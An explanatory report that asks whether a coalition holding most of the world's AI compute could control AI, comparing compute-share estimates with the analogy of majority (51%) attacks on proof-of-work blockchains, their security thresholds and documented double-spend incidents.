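# Would Holding Most of the World's Compute Secure Control over AI?

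## What is the claim, and who holds the world's compute?

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Almost all of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, and demand still exceeds supply. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the performance of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A data centre with 1,000 chips that each run twice as fast as an H100 counts as 2,000 H100-equivalents.

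AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Training a leading model occupies a very large number of chips at once, often for months. Inference is running the finished model, and each answer takes a little compute. One running copy needs far less compute than training did, but a service with millions of users needs a great deal in total. A ban on running an existing model would apply to everyone who has a copy and enough chips to run it, rather than just the few conspicuous projects affected by a ban on training very large models.

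Compute attracts people who want to govern AI because it is easier to get hold of than the other ingredients. Data and ideas travel as files. Chips are objects, and a great many of them in one place draw a great deal of electricity. By December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips on more than 200 megawatts, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recount. Chips also leave traces in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a mismatch that, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, fits some $3 billion of smuggled chips. (The same numbers show that a buyer can get chips past a border and that outsiders may notice only afterwards.)

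A government can also refuse to let chips leave the country. US export controls, for example, restrict sales of the best chips to China. Such restrictions are effective because few firms can supply a substitute. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. New factories take years to build, so a buyer refused by the main suppliers cannot quickly go elsewhere.

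### Three versions of one claim

Many plans for governing AI assume that a coalition with a compute majority, meaning more than half of the world's AI compute, could make everyone else obey its rules for AI. A coalition here means states, companies or both that agree to act together.

People who rely on this idea often mean something weaker than the sentence above. Suppose a coalition wants its rivals to follow a rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size. A coalition that *leads* in AI has better models than its rivals, or more of them. Its lead doesn't by itself stop a rival from training a forbidden model, though the coalition may be better prepared for the result. A coalition with *leverage* can offer or withhold something the rival wants, such as chips or access to models, but the rival may decide that training the forbidden model is worth going without it. A coalition with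 *enforcement power* can make the rival follow the rule against its will. To do that, it has to find and stop the forbidden training run on chips the rival already owns.

Neither a lead in compute nor leverage over others guarantees control over AI. A leader may have nothing that a particular opponent needs, and leverage does not require a majority of compute. The Netherlands hosts a small part of the world's AI chips, but the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, says that if Europe had a "meaningful share" of compute, foreign companies and governments would "think twice about restricting its access to AI models". This leverage is defensive, and the ambitious version of the scenario gives Europe only 15% of compute.

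*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, makes the plainest case for leading. "Pacing" means slowing the most advanced AI development on purpose. Parrack thinks the United States could do this without losing out to China, because it has about nine times as much AI compute and, as AI improves, that advantage brings faster research, with more AI researchers running more experiments in parallel, and more AI workers in the economy and, if need be, the armed forces. The argument does not require China to follow any American rule. Parrack also addresses an awkward objection, that China might pool its compute while the United States could not.

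Phillips-Robins and colleagues use stronger language in the Carnegie report, writing that the countries which host the data centres will shape AI's future: "who controls it, what values it contains, how it is used". They want democracies to pool land, power, capital and supply chains so that AI development stays centred in their countries. But the control they describe is the influence a country gets from being where AI is built, and they hedge it, writing that leading democracies "will have a shot at ensuring" that AI is safe. Their claim is about leading in AI, with some hope of also setting norms. The cooperation they sketch includes faster approval for one another's investments, joint industrial policy for critical minerals, shared safety research, and common standards for reporting incidents. These are arrangements among members, and a government outside the coalition could ignore the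 reporting standards.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes two scenarios for that year. In the favourable one, the United States and its allies have closed the gaps in export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which turn up better training methods, and that better models then help to build their successors. It says the lead would give democracies room to set "the rules and norms of frontier AI systems", and give the United States "significant leverage with which to incentivize cooperation from Beijing". Such leverage would make agreement more attractive to Beijing, but Beijing could still decline.

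In the paper, Anthropic puts American models only "several months" ahead despite a far larger gap in chips, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link between compute and lead. Anthropic attributes the narrow lead to smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output. If that diagnosis is right, closing those channels would widen the lead. However, Anthropic competes with these Chinese developers and would gain from the measures it recommends.

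The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the leverage claim most directly. Chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) concludes from this shortage that the United States has "greater leverage". That leverage comes from the flow of new chips, so it would weaken if supply caught up with demand, no matter what share of the existing stock Americans held.

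None of these authors quite asserts that holding most of the world's compute would give the power to enforce rules on everyone else. The plans that need this power are those to halt or hold back AI development worldwide, such as the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and "Plan A" in the scenario *AI 2040*, because a halt fails if a determined outsider can carry on.

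### Counting the world's chips

The most familiar number in this debate is that the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI put China second with 15%. The 75% comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and is the US share, in May 2025, of the total performance of the GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips wired together) in the paper's dataset. The dataset contains 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. It covers perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to a short news brief, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*. It probably undercounts China most. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, reused the data and treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China publishes little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still used the May 2025 share in June 2026.

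Better data came in October 2026, when Epoch AI released a database of AI chip imports, updated on 12 November. Its researchers follow customs records instead of looking for individual data centres. This works because nearly all the chips pass through Taiwan. They then add the chips that countries make for themselves. They find that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world.

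The 75% and 72% figures come from different methods, so the drop is not evidence of an American decline. 何 reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. According to the same article, China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of their performance, because many of its chips are weaker models.

A third way to count compute is by owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies and groups of customers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Europe 2031 uses this database to derive a Chinese share of about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts of power. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so counting in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing capacity. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at roughly 5%.

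| What the figure counts | Period | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known GPU clusters, by location (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Chips by country of destination, from customs and production data (Epoch AI) | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| New compute only, from the same data (何) | first half of 2026 | 78% | not given | not given |
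| Chips by owner, in H100-equivalents (Europe 2031) | 2026 | not given | about 5% | not given |
| Chips by owner, in gigawatts (Europe 2031) | 2026 | not given | 11.5% | Europe about 5% |

The American advantage over China in compute is 5 to 1 in the cluster data and about 7 to 1 in the import data. Parrack's ratio is 9 to 1, and the ratio in one study that Anthropic cites is roughly 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its controls. The American lead is large in every estimate, but its exact size depends on the dataset, and so does any argument that relies on it.

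Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about the Chinese figure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. An error of that size would change China's share by a few percentage points, and the US would still hold a majority.

### Location, ownership and law

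Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. The chips count as Malaysian by location and American by owner, but the developer in China decides what they compute. Malaysian law applies to the building, American law applies to the company, and the sale of the chips fell under American export rules.

Similar cases are common. Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asia, according to press reports cited by Anthropic. American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it as of May. Epoch AI excludes such use from its smuggling estimates because current rules generally permit Chinese customers to rent compute abroad. Ownership is a poor guide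 to use in America too. Epoch AI points out that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use.

Planned projects will make it even harder to assign compute to a single country. The United Arab Emirates is to host a five-gigawatt campus that the Emirati company G42 will build and run with several American firms. Whether its chips belong in an American total depends on who owns them. The US government's ability to switch them off would depend on contracts and on the Emirati government.

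*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge survey of 47 countries and territories, distinguishes where a company has its headquarters from where it operates. Swiss companies hold nine of the AI supply chain positions it tracks, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by its companies and four located on its territory. Liu and Turobov write that having either the headquarters or the operations gives a government some options, but neither alone establishes control.

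Even a chip that an American company owns on American soil may run a rival's AI models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how the infrastructure behind America's advantage also helps Chinese models spread. A coalition could forbid its own companies from hosting rivals' models, but until it does, its share of the world's chips overstates its control over what those chips run.

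### How much there is, and what two coalitions would hold

Estimates of the world's total compute come mainly from chip sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes a dataset of shipments from the main chip designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. In January 2026 the dataset put the world's stock above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By April the implied total was near 20 million, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's compute.

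That number is already out of date. Epoch AI calculates that the compute in newly sold chips doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google. Total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents grew at that pace through 2026, it would reach around 50 million by the end of the year, though this is an extrapolation.

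According to the import data, a coalition of the United States and its allies would hold between 72% of the world's compute, if the allies add nothing, and about 90%, if every country except China joins. Adding Europe's 5% to the American 72% would give about 77%, though the two figures come from different counts. Other allies may add little for now, since Australia and South Korea have no major AI data centres publicly known to be in operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Allies do contribute to the supply of future chips, through Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. China, which is outside this coalition, has about 10% of the world's compute, or some 2 million H100-equivalents out of a total of 20 million. It also has its own chip industry and the only well-funded developers outside the United States who are, in Anthropic's judgement,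 trying to reach the frontier of AI.

A coalition of the United States and China would hold about 82% of the world's compute. The remaining 18%, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents based on the same total, is spread across Europe, the Gulf, India, Japan and many other places, most of which buy their chips from American companies. This coalition would leave more compute outside than a broad American alliance would, but no outsider would have a share close to China's.

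Europe 2031 forecasts that in 2031 the United States would have a little under 70% of the world's compute, measured in gigawatts, China 15%, Europe 5% and the rest of the world 11%. Either coalition would keep its majority. The United States alone would also have a majority, as it does today, if we counted all the chips on a country's territory as held by its government. But five American companies own more than two thirds of the world's AI compute.

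## Why does a majority of computing power rule a proof-of-work blockchain?

Holding more than half of the computing power on a proof-of-work blockchain gives a limited kind of control over it. This has been proved mathematically. A blockchain is a shared ledger. Many computers each keep a copy, and no bank or government decides which copy is right. Proof of work is one way for them to agree, in which computers compete to add entries by performing computation. The digital currency Bitcoin works this way. The computing power that participants use on such a blockchain is its hash rate. A majority attack, or 51% attack, uses more than half of the hash rate to replace or block recent entries.

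### How proof of work puts payments in order

Suppose Alice pays Bob with a digital coin. She signs the payment with a secret key, and anyone can check that the signature is hers. But the signature does not show whether she has already sent the same coin to Carol. A bank prevents this kind of double-spending by keeping the record of payments itself and refusing the later one. *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper published under the pseudonym Nakamoto, introduced a currency meant to work without a bank. Strangers then need another way to agree on which payment came first.

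In Nakamoto's design, votes are counted by computation, which costs money and which nobody can fake. Nakamoto's paper calls this "one-CPU-one-vote". If every network address had a vote instead, one person could pose as thousands, and whoever controlled the most addresses would win.

Users send their payments to the whole network. Computers called miners each collect payments into a batch, called a block, and try to solve a puzzle based on it. The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any data into a random-looking number called a hash. If one character of the data changes, the number changes completely. The miner has to find some extra text that, when added to the block, makes the hash fall below a target. Nobody knows a better method than trying one text after another, but checking a solution takes only one calculation. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) gives the example of a block from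 January 2024 whose hash began with 19 zeros. A single try has about one chance in 75 billion trillion of producing such a hash.

The miner who solves the puzzle first sends the block to everyone else, who check it and show that they accept it by starting work on the next one. The winner receives new coins and the fees attached to the payments, which in recent years averaged about $250,000 per block, according to Budish. Every 2,016 blocks the software adjusts the target so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines have joined. Each try has the same chance of success, so a miner with 20% of the hash rate finds about 20% of the blocks.

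Each block also contains the hash of the block before it, which links the blocks into a chain. If someone alters a payment in an old block, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the one recorded in the next block. To repair the chain, the forger has to solve the puzzle again for the altered block and every block after it, while the other miners keep adding new ones.

### The rule that gives computing power its force

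Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same moment, and for a while there are two versions of the ledger. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) gives a figure of about once every 60 blocks for Bitcoin's early years. Under Nakamoto's rule, everyone works on the longest chain, so when the next block makes one version longer, the miners working on the other version switch to it. This replacement of recent blocks by a competing version is called a reorganisation.

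Some blocks take more work than others, so the longest chain may not contain the most work. Harding's *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details*, a list of corrections to Nakamoto's paper, notes that since July 2010 Bitcoin's software has compared the total work in each chain instead of the number of blocks.

Under this rule, it does not matter who built a chain or when it first appeared. A computer that has been offline for a week can rejoin, add up the work in each chain and pick the one with the most, without trusting anybody. For the same reason, an attacker who can build a chain with more work than the honest one can replace the record. The honest participants will adopt the attacker's chain by following the rule, so the attacker doesn't have to break into their computers or threaten them.

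A large stock of mining machines lets its owner compute hashes very fast. This gives the owner power over the ledger only because everyone else has agreed in advance to accept whichever chain contains the most work. If they dropped that rule, the owner would have the same hash rate but no special power over the ledger.

### The catch-up race

To work out how much computing power an attacker needs, Nakamoto models the attack as a race between honest miners and an attacker whose chain is *z* blocks behind. Let *p* be the probability that honest miners find the next block and *q* the probability that the attacker does, so that *p* + *q* = 1. The gap grows by one block when honest miners find the next block and shrinks by one when the attacker does.

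Call the chance of ever making up a single block *r*. With probability *q* the attacker finds the next block and has made it up at once. With probability *p* the honest miners find it, and the attacker now has to make up two blocks, which has a chance of *r* × *r*. So *r* = *q* + *p r*². This equation has two solutions, *r* = 1 and *r* = *q*/*p*. The second one applies when the attacker is weaker than the honest miners. Making up *z* blocks means making up one block *z* times in a row, which gives Nakamoto's result:

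- If *q* < *p*, the probability of ever catching up is (*q*/*p*)^*z*.
- If *q* ≥ *p*, the probability is 1.

For an attacker who is six blocks behind, the formula gives these chances:

| Attacker's share of the hash rate | *q*/*p* | Chance of ever catching up from six blocks behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.0002% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.6% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 8.8% |
| 45% | 0.82 | 30% |
| 49% | 0.96 | 79% |
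| 50% or more | 1 or more | 100% |

An attacker with 45% of the computing power already has a 30% chance of catching up from six blocks behind, so the odds don't jump sharply between 49% and 51%. Waiting until the gap is 60 blocks cuts that attacker's chance to about 0.0006%, but no amount of waiting makes a payment safe against an attacker with half or more of the computing power.

These catch-up probabilities assume that we know how far behind the attacker is. A shopkeeper who waits for five blocks before handing over the goods does not know how many blocks the attacker has secretly built in the meantime. Nakamoto's double-spend table accounts for this and gives a higher risk. An attacker with 30% of the hash rate has a 1.4% chance of catching up from five blocks behind, but a shopkeeper who waits for five blocks faces a 17.7% risk from the same attacker. To get the risk below 0.1%, the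 shopkeeper would have to wait for 24 blocks, or about four hours. If the attacker had 45%, the wait would be 340 blocks, or more than two days.

The formula also assumes that the attacker has unlimited time. An attacker with exactly half of the hash rate is certain to catch up eventually, but the average wait is infinite, a standard result about random walks. An attacker with a bare majority may also need a long time, though one with a large majority catches up quickly.

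### What a majority can and cannot do

An attacker with a lasting majority of computing power can reverse its own recent payments. It pays for something, receives it, and then replaces the blocks that contain the payment with blocks that send the coins elsewhere. The attacker can also keep other people's payments out of the ledger by omitting them from its own blocks and extending its chain faster than any chain that includes them. *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) adds that such an attacker can collect all the block rewards, since it can exclude every other miner's blocks from the chain.

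The attacker cannot spend other people's coins, because that requires their signatures, and hashing power does not help forge them. It also cannot create coins beyond the fixed reward, because every full node (a computer that checks the whole ledger) tests each block against the rules and rejects an invalid one no matter how much work it contains. Harding stresses that hash rate determines only the order of payments, not the rules. Most full nodes today do not mine, so they contribute nothing to the hash rate. Disputes over Bitcoin's rules have tested this division of power between miners and full nodes.

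The protection covers only people who do the checking, so a majority has somewhat more power over those who don't. Nakamoto describes lighter software that checks the work in a chain but not the payments, and warns that an attacker with a majority could fool it with invented payments for as long as the majority lasted. Harding mentions that some owners of mining hardware also start building on new blocks before making sure they are valid.

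### Is one half the true line?

Nakamoto's calculation assumes that the honest miners always work on the same chain. But an attacker might show different blocks to different miners, so that they split up and extend competing chains.

*The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol* (Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos, 2024; first version 2015) closed much of this gap with the first formal analysis of Bitcoin's core. Its model has a fixed number of participants with equal computing power. The attacker controls some of them, may behave in any way and may disguise where its messages come from. The paper proves that if honest participants ignore the last few blocks in their copies of the blockchain, the rest of those copies will almost certainly agree. It follows that a payment buried under enough blocks stays there permanently, and that honest users' payments eventually enter the ledger. Both results hold as long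 as the attacker has less than half of the hash rate and messages travel much faster than miners find blocks.

Bitcoin meets the condition about messages, since a block takes seconds to spread and about ten minutes to find. Some other currencies use much shorter intervals between blocks, as little as a minute, to make payments faster. Garay and colleagues write that an honest majority alone is not enough for their proof to work for those currencies.

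They also prove that an attacker with a share *q* of the hash rate may end up with as much as *q*/(1 − *q*) of the blocks in the final chain. With 40% of the hash rate, that is up to two thirds of the blocks. Honest miners can therefore hold a majority of the computing power and still contribute a minority of the blocks. The ledger remains secure in the sense of the proof, because honest blocks keep entering the chain, but payments may have to wait longer for an honest block.

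The exact line came in 2020. Dembo, Tse and colleagues (2020), in *Everything is a Race and Nakamoto Always Wins*, show that the chain is secure if the attacker's share β satisfies

β < (1 − β) / (1 + (1 − β)λΔ)

Here λ is the rate at which all miners together find blocks, and Δ is the longest time a message takes to reach everyone. Their product, λΔ, is the average number of blocks miners find during one delay of that length. If messages were instant, λΔ would be zero and the condition would be β < 1 − β, which means β must be less than one half. With a delay, honest miners who have not yet heard of the newest block waste effort on a rival to it. The attacker in the model avoids this waste because its machines communicate instantly.

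For blocks every ten minutes, as in Bitcoin, and a delay of ten seconds, the formula gives a threshold of 49.8%, so one half is nearly right. With the same delay, the threshold falls to 47.9% for blocks every minute, and it would fall to 38.2% if miners found one block per delay on average. *The Longest-Chain Protocol Under Random Delays* (2021) points out that most messages arrive sooner than the longest delay, so the true threshold may be a little higher than the formula implies.

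Dembo and colleagues also show that the simple race is the worst attack. Any attack, however complicated, amounts to a set of attacker's chains that start from different honest blocks and race against the honest chain. None of them can grow faster than the one chain an attacker would build by putting all its power into a single race. If the attacker is too weak to win that race, every so often an honest block appears that none of the attacker's earlier chains will ever overtake, and everything up to that block is permanent. An attacker below the threshold therefore gains nothing lasting from sending different blocks to different miners.

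The same paper shows how much the threshold depends on the type of resource. Chia is a blockchain that counts disk space instead of hash rate. The same disk space can compete to extend every block in the ledger at once, whereas a miner's computation can extend only one block at a time, and an attacker can exploit this difference. Chia's threshold is 1/(1 + *e*), or about 27%, even if messages arrive instantly. In this model, an attacker with 30% of the disk space could rewrite Chia's ledger, while one with 30% of Bitcoin's hash rate could not count on rewriting blocks deep in the chain.

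### How a minority can gain

All of these results concern control of the ledger. Eyal and Sirer studied mining rewards, and found that a group with less than half of the hash rate can earn more than its fair share through selfish mining. The group delays publishing the blocks it finds, which causes honest miners to waste more of their work than the group does.

The share at which this becomes profitable depends on how often the group's blocks reach other miners first. The threshold is close to zero for a group whose blocks always do, and one third for a badly connected group. Eyal and Sirer proposed a small software change that would raise the threshold to one quarter for any group whose threshold was lower. Sapirshtein and colleagues then computed the best possible strategies and found slightly lower thresholds, with some gain possible below one quarter even under the proposed change. When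 they allowed for network delay, a miner of any size could gain a little by occasionally breaking the rule.

Eyal and Sirer warn that if a selfish group earns more per machine, other miners have a reason to join it, and it might grow until it has a majority. Harding accepts the point and suggests that Nakamoto's "majority" should now read "about 30%".

That is probably too strong. The argument depends on selfish mining being worthwhile in practice, which is disputed. The literature review *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024) reports the objection that wasted blocks slow the whole chain down, which also reduces the selfish group's income. Sapirshtein and colleagues had already noted that Bitcoin's regular adjustment of the puzzle makes up for this in the long run. But in the best-documented attempt, a group that produced about 23% of the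 blocks on Monero earned no more than it would have by honest mining, as Lee and Kim found in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025). And even if a group with 30% of the computing power collects extra rewards, it still can't permanently exclude a payment or reverse one that is deep in the chain.

### Where the line is one third

Computer scientists had studied agreement among unreliable machines for decades before Bitcoin, and their best-known result requires that fewer than one third of the machines be faulty. The problem is called Byzantine agreement, after a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. Participants know who the others are and have one vote each, and a faulty one may do anything, including telling different things to different participants. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025)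 restates the classic result that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones, and that 2*f* + 1 members must agree before a decision counts.

A single traitor can make honest participants act on different decisions. Suppose Ann, Ben and a traitor must choose between plan X and plan Y. Two votes have to be enough for a decision, because otherwise the traitor could block it by staying silent. But then the traitor can tell Ann "I vote for X" and tell Ben "I vote for Y". If Ann prefers X and Ben prefers Y, each of them counts two votes and they carry out different plans.

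Now suppose there is a fourth participant, Cleo, who is honest, and a plan needs three votes. If the traitor stays silent, the three honest participants can still decide. If the traitor votes for both X and Y, each plan still needs two honest votes. That would take four honest votes, and there are only three, so the group cannot split.

In such a system, a coalition with just over half of the votes cannot pass a decision alone. It can block one by refusing to vote, but so can a coalition with a little more than a third of the votes.

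Budish observes that Nakamoto's system raised the tolerable share of attackers from one third to one half. It did so under different conditions, in which participants need no list of members, but messages must travel quickly compared with the time between blocks, and a payment becomes more certain over time but never quite final. Some voting systems can also exceed the one-third limit. Budish notes that a group can tolerate any number of traitors if its messages always arrive within a known time and its members know one another's cryptographic keys in advance.

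Garay and colleagues also arrived at a limit of one third, but in a different way. They used a blockchain to settle a yes-or-no question by counting the answers written in its blocks. This is safe only if the attacker has less than one third of the hash rate, because with one third it could supply half of the blocks. When they had participants attach a separate proof of work to each answer, and counted those answers instead of the blocks, the limit went back up to one half, even though the computing power was the same.

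### What it costs to hold a majority

Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks that a threshold is the wrong measure of security for an open system. A company that runs its own database can control who has access to its servers, so it can plan around knowing that the database survives as long as fewer than a third of them fail. But anyone can join Bitcoin, so besides knowing that an attacker needs a majority of the computing power, we have to ask what that majority costs and whether the attack would be worth it.

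His argument, which he first circulated in 2018, takes three steps. Miners compete for the block reward until there is no profit left in joining. If *N* is the amount of computing power they run, *c* the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to find a block, and *R* the reward per block, then

*N c* = *R*

An attacker from outside has to bring more computing power than all the honest miners combined. Say it brings *A* times as much, where *A* is greater than 1, and needs it for a time *t*, counted in blocks. The attack costs *A t N c*. To deter it, this cost must be greater than *V*, the value of a successful attack:

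*A t N c* > *V*

Since *N c* equals *R*, the two conditions combine into

*R* > *V* / (*A t*)

The payment to miners for each block must therefore be large compared with what an attacker could gain from one attack. Suppose an attack takes as much work as the honest miners do in a day. At $250,000 per block, they earn about $36 million a day, so the system is safe against attacks worth less than that. To protect it against a $36 billion attack, users would have to pay miners about $36 billion every day, even if no one attacked. In Budish's main scenario, protecting the system against a $40 billion attack would cost as much as the world economy produces.

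Budish compares Bitcoin's security to that of a bank that relies only on guards at the door. An ordinary bank can also count on the police, who protect many banks at once, and on courts that may send robbers to prison. Bitcoin, in its pure form, has only the guards, and it needs enough of them at every moment to outnumber any gang that might attack. Past spending on guards doesn't protect it today. Likewise, an attacker controls new blocks only as long as it keeps paying for a majority of the computing power.

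The real cost may be even lower, because an attacker whose chain wins also collects that chain's block rewards, which pay for the attacker's computation. Budish proves that the net cost is zero under ideal conditions for the attacker. He calls those conditions unrealistic because they require, among other things, that the attack not reduce the currency's value.

That last condition is also the basis of the main reply to his argument. Nakamoto had suggested that a greedy attacker with a majority would earn more by following the rules than by undermining a system that holds its own wealth. The reply is stronger now that miners use specialised chips with no other use. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's machines would become nearly worthless, so the attack would cost their whole purchase price as well as a few hours' running costs. Budish accepts this and estimates that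 it makes an attack a thousand to ten thousand times more expensive, which is perhaps enough to explain why nobody has attacked the largest currencies in this way.

He doesn't find it reassuring, though. The defence works only if an attack would make the currency collapse, which gives anyone who wants a collapse a reason to attack. Lee and Kim note that this is known as a Goldfinger attack, in which the attacker gains from the damage to the currency rather than from mining rewards. A hostile government could have such a motive, and losing some machines might not deter it.

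Another reply is to punish the attacker directly. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain Ethereum, wrote in 2016 that after an attack a community could change the puzzle to make the attacker's specialised machines useless. But he thought this would work only once, and that the attacker could then strike again and again. In 2022 Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake, in which participants vote with coins that they lock up as a deposit. The software can confiscate a cheater's deposit. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines whether a system can take an attacker's capital and spare everyone else's. The paper proves that this is impossible for a broad class of systems that includes Bitcoin. It is possible for a class that includes Ethereum, but only if the network is very reliable and the attacker holds less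 than two thirds of the deposits. A larger attacker can escape the punishment because it controls the process that would impose it.

Others concede that this kind of security is expensive and propose using it only for occasional large transfers with long waiting periods, while ordinary companies handle everyday payments. Budish finds this one of the more promising ideas. However, it relies on trust from outside the blockchain, and he leaves open what the blockchain would then add. He expects that this outside trust would involve the law if large sums were in dispute.

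## What have majorities achieved on real blockchains?

Attackers have gained majorities of hash rate many times, almost always on small currencies and to take back money they had just spent. The usual victim is an exchange, a company where customers deposit and trade coins. The attacker deposits coins, trades them for another currency and withdraws that currency. A reorganisation then removes the deposit from the ledger, and the exchange bears the loss. Exchanges protect themselves by waiting for a number of confirmations, the blocks that miners add on top of the one containing the deposit. A reorganisation hurts them only if it reaches deeper than those blocks.

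### Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic

In May 2018 attackers took at least $18 million from exchanges on Bitcoin Gold, an offshoot of Bitcoin that people can mine with ordinary graphics cards, according to *Bitcoin Spinoff Hacked in Rare ‘51% Attack’* (Roberts, 2018). That estimate assumes that 76 suspicious transactions all belonged to the attack. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) gives $17.5 million and calls these by far the largest known double-spends. *Exploring the Attack Surface of Blockchain* (Saad, Spaulding and colleagues, 2019) gives only $5 million for five currencies that attackers hit in May and June 2018, including Bitcoin Gold, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures.

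Bitcoin Gold's developers changed the puzzle that miners solve, hoping to shut out anyone who had gathered hash rate for the old one. The change didn't keep attackers away for long. In January 2020 two reorganisations, 14 and 15 blocks deep, reversed payments worth about $70,000. Both went just past the 12 confirmations that the exchange Binance required before customers could withdraw Bitcoin Gold. Binance then raised its requirement to 20.

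In 2016 a thief drained $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Most users adopted new software that returned the money, but a minority kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic. In January 2019 an attacker reorganised more than 100 Ethereum Classic blocks at a time. According to ITPro's *Coinbase halts trading of Ethereum Classic after attack*, the exchange Coinbase halted trading in the currency and first counted 88,500 double-spent coins, then 219,500, worth about $1.1 million.

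Three much deeper attacks followed in August 2020. In the first, the attacker took more than 800,000 coins, worth about $5.6 million, according to CoinDesk's *Reorg attacks*. The second came within five days. The third replaced over 7,000 blocks, which the mining company Bitfly estimated at around two days of mining, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020).

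| Currency | Date | Blocks replaced | Amount double-spent | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | May 2018 | not given | $17.5 to 18 million | Developers changed the puzzle |
| Ethereum Classic | January 2019 | more than 100 | $1.1 million | Exchanges halted trading or waited longer |
| Bitcoin Gold | January 2020 | 14 and 15 | $70,000 | Binance waited longer |
| Bitcoin Gold | July 2020 | none | none (attacker sought $75,000) | Pools and exchanges had already agreed to reject the attacker's chain |
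| Ethereum Classic | early August 2020 | 3,693 | $5.6 million | Another attack within five days |
| Ethereum Classic | five days later | about 4,000 | not given | Another attack the same month |
| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | more than 7,000 | not given | Developers changed how the software chooses between chains |

### What the Reorg Tracker counted

These attacks became known because an exchange or a mining company noticed them. Someone who downloads a blockchain afterwards gets only the winning version, so an attack that nobody saw at the time may leave no trace. James Lovejoy built a system, which became known as the Reorg Tracker, to record reorganisations as they happened. He describes it in his MIT master's thesis, *An empirical analysis of chain reorganizations* (Lovejoy, 2020).

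Between July 2019 and February 2020, the tracker followed 20 proof-of-work currencies, including Bitcoin and Ethereum. Most of the reorganisations it logged were accidental and removed only one or two blocks. By contrast, six attacks on Litecoin Cash within four days each removed between 40 and 100 blocks, and each time coins that had gone to one address ended up at another.

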